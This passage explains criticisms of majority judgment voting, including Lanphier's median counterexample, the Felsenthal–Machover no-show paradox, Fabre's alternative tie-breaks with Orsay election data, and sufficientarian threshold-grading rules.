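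Balinski and Laraki reply that head-to-head majorities can also mislead. Suppose 40 per cent of voters grade one candidate Good, 35 per cent Pass and 25 per cent Bad, while a second candidate gets 35, 30 and 35 per cent. The first has the better grades, yet 60 per cent of voters may still prefer the second. That is a fair point about majorities, but it doesn't resolve Lanphier's example. If we sort each candidate's 99 scores there from highest to lowest, A is ahead in 98 places and B is ahead only in the middle one, which decides the winner.

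Any one of the 49 voters who gave B 52 could have prevented this result by giving B 0 instead, which would have lowered B's median to 0. The rule produces a result that 98 voters dislike unless one of them lies about a grade.

The example depends on an electorate split into two nearly equal camps, with hardly any scores near the middle. The disagreements in the French data are milder. In one of the three Orsay precincts, majority judgment elected Royal, although the grades implied that Bayrou would have beaten her by 53.5 per cent to 46.5 in a two-way vote. In 10,000 samples of 201 ballots from the nationally representative set, Bayrou beat both main rivals head to head in 8,390 but won under majority judgment in 4,402. Balinski and Laraki count this in the rule's favour, because they think a rule that nearly always elects centrists is bad for politics.

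### How turning out can hurt a favourite

The voting theorists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover objected in 2008 that voters can get a better result by staying at home. Suppose five voters score A 9, 6, 5, 3 and 0, and B 9, 7, 4, 2 and 0. A wins with a median of 5 to B's 4. Two more voters who prefer A then arrive, and each gives A 9 and B 7. Their votes raise A's median to 6 and B's to 7, so B wins.

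A lost because these voters gave B 7s, which were well above B's old median. If they had given B 0, A would have won by 6 to 2. So voters who know about this problem have one more reason to mark down a rival they quite like.

In *Judge*, Balinski and Laraki answer that any rule that always elects a candidate who wins every head-to-head contest has the same flaw. They also say that in practice the flaw would affect majority judgment less often than ordinary majority votes end in a tie. Score voting avoids the flaw if every voter scores every candidate, but it gives voters much more reason to exaggerate.

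### Other ways to break ties

The tie-break matters a great deal when the scale is short, as at Orsay, and under majority judgment a small shift in grades can reverse the result. Suppose Reed and Stone both have a median of Good. Reed has 32 per cent of grades above Good and 14 per cent below, while Stone has 46 per cent above and 44 per cent below. Majority judgment goes by the largest of these four shares, which is Stone's 46 per cent above, so Stone wins. If just 2 per cent of voters move Stone from above Good to below it, the largest share becomes Stone's 46 per cent below, and Stone loses.

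The economist Adrien Fabre proposed three alternative tie-breaks in 2020. The first subtracts the share of grades below the median from the share above it, which gives Reed 18 points and Stone 2. The second divides that difference by the total share above and below, and the third divides it by the share exactly at the median. Reed wins under all three, both before and after the 2 per cent change their minds. At Orsay, all three would have ranked Bayrou, Royal and Sarkozy in the same order as majority judgment did. None of them fixes the problem in Lanphier's example, where the medians differ and so no tie-break is used.

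### Grading against a standard

Some groups use grades to decide who meets a standard, so one person's passing doesn't prevent anyone else from passing. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci, 2026) studies rules that mark each person as having enough or not, based on observable facts about their situation. The group votes only on where to set the threshold. When voters have single-peaked preferences over thresholds, several procedures are strategy-proof, including simple majority with an odd number of voters.

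A committee that awards a certificate to everyone above a pass mark could similarly vote on the mark before it sees the candidates. Nobody would then gain by marking down a rival's candidate. But if members also grade the candidates, a member can still exaggerate a grade to help a friend pass.
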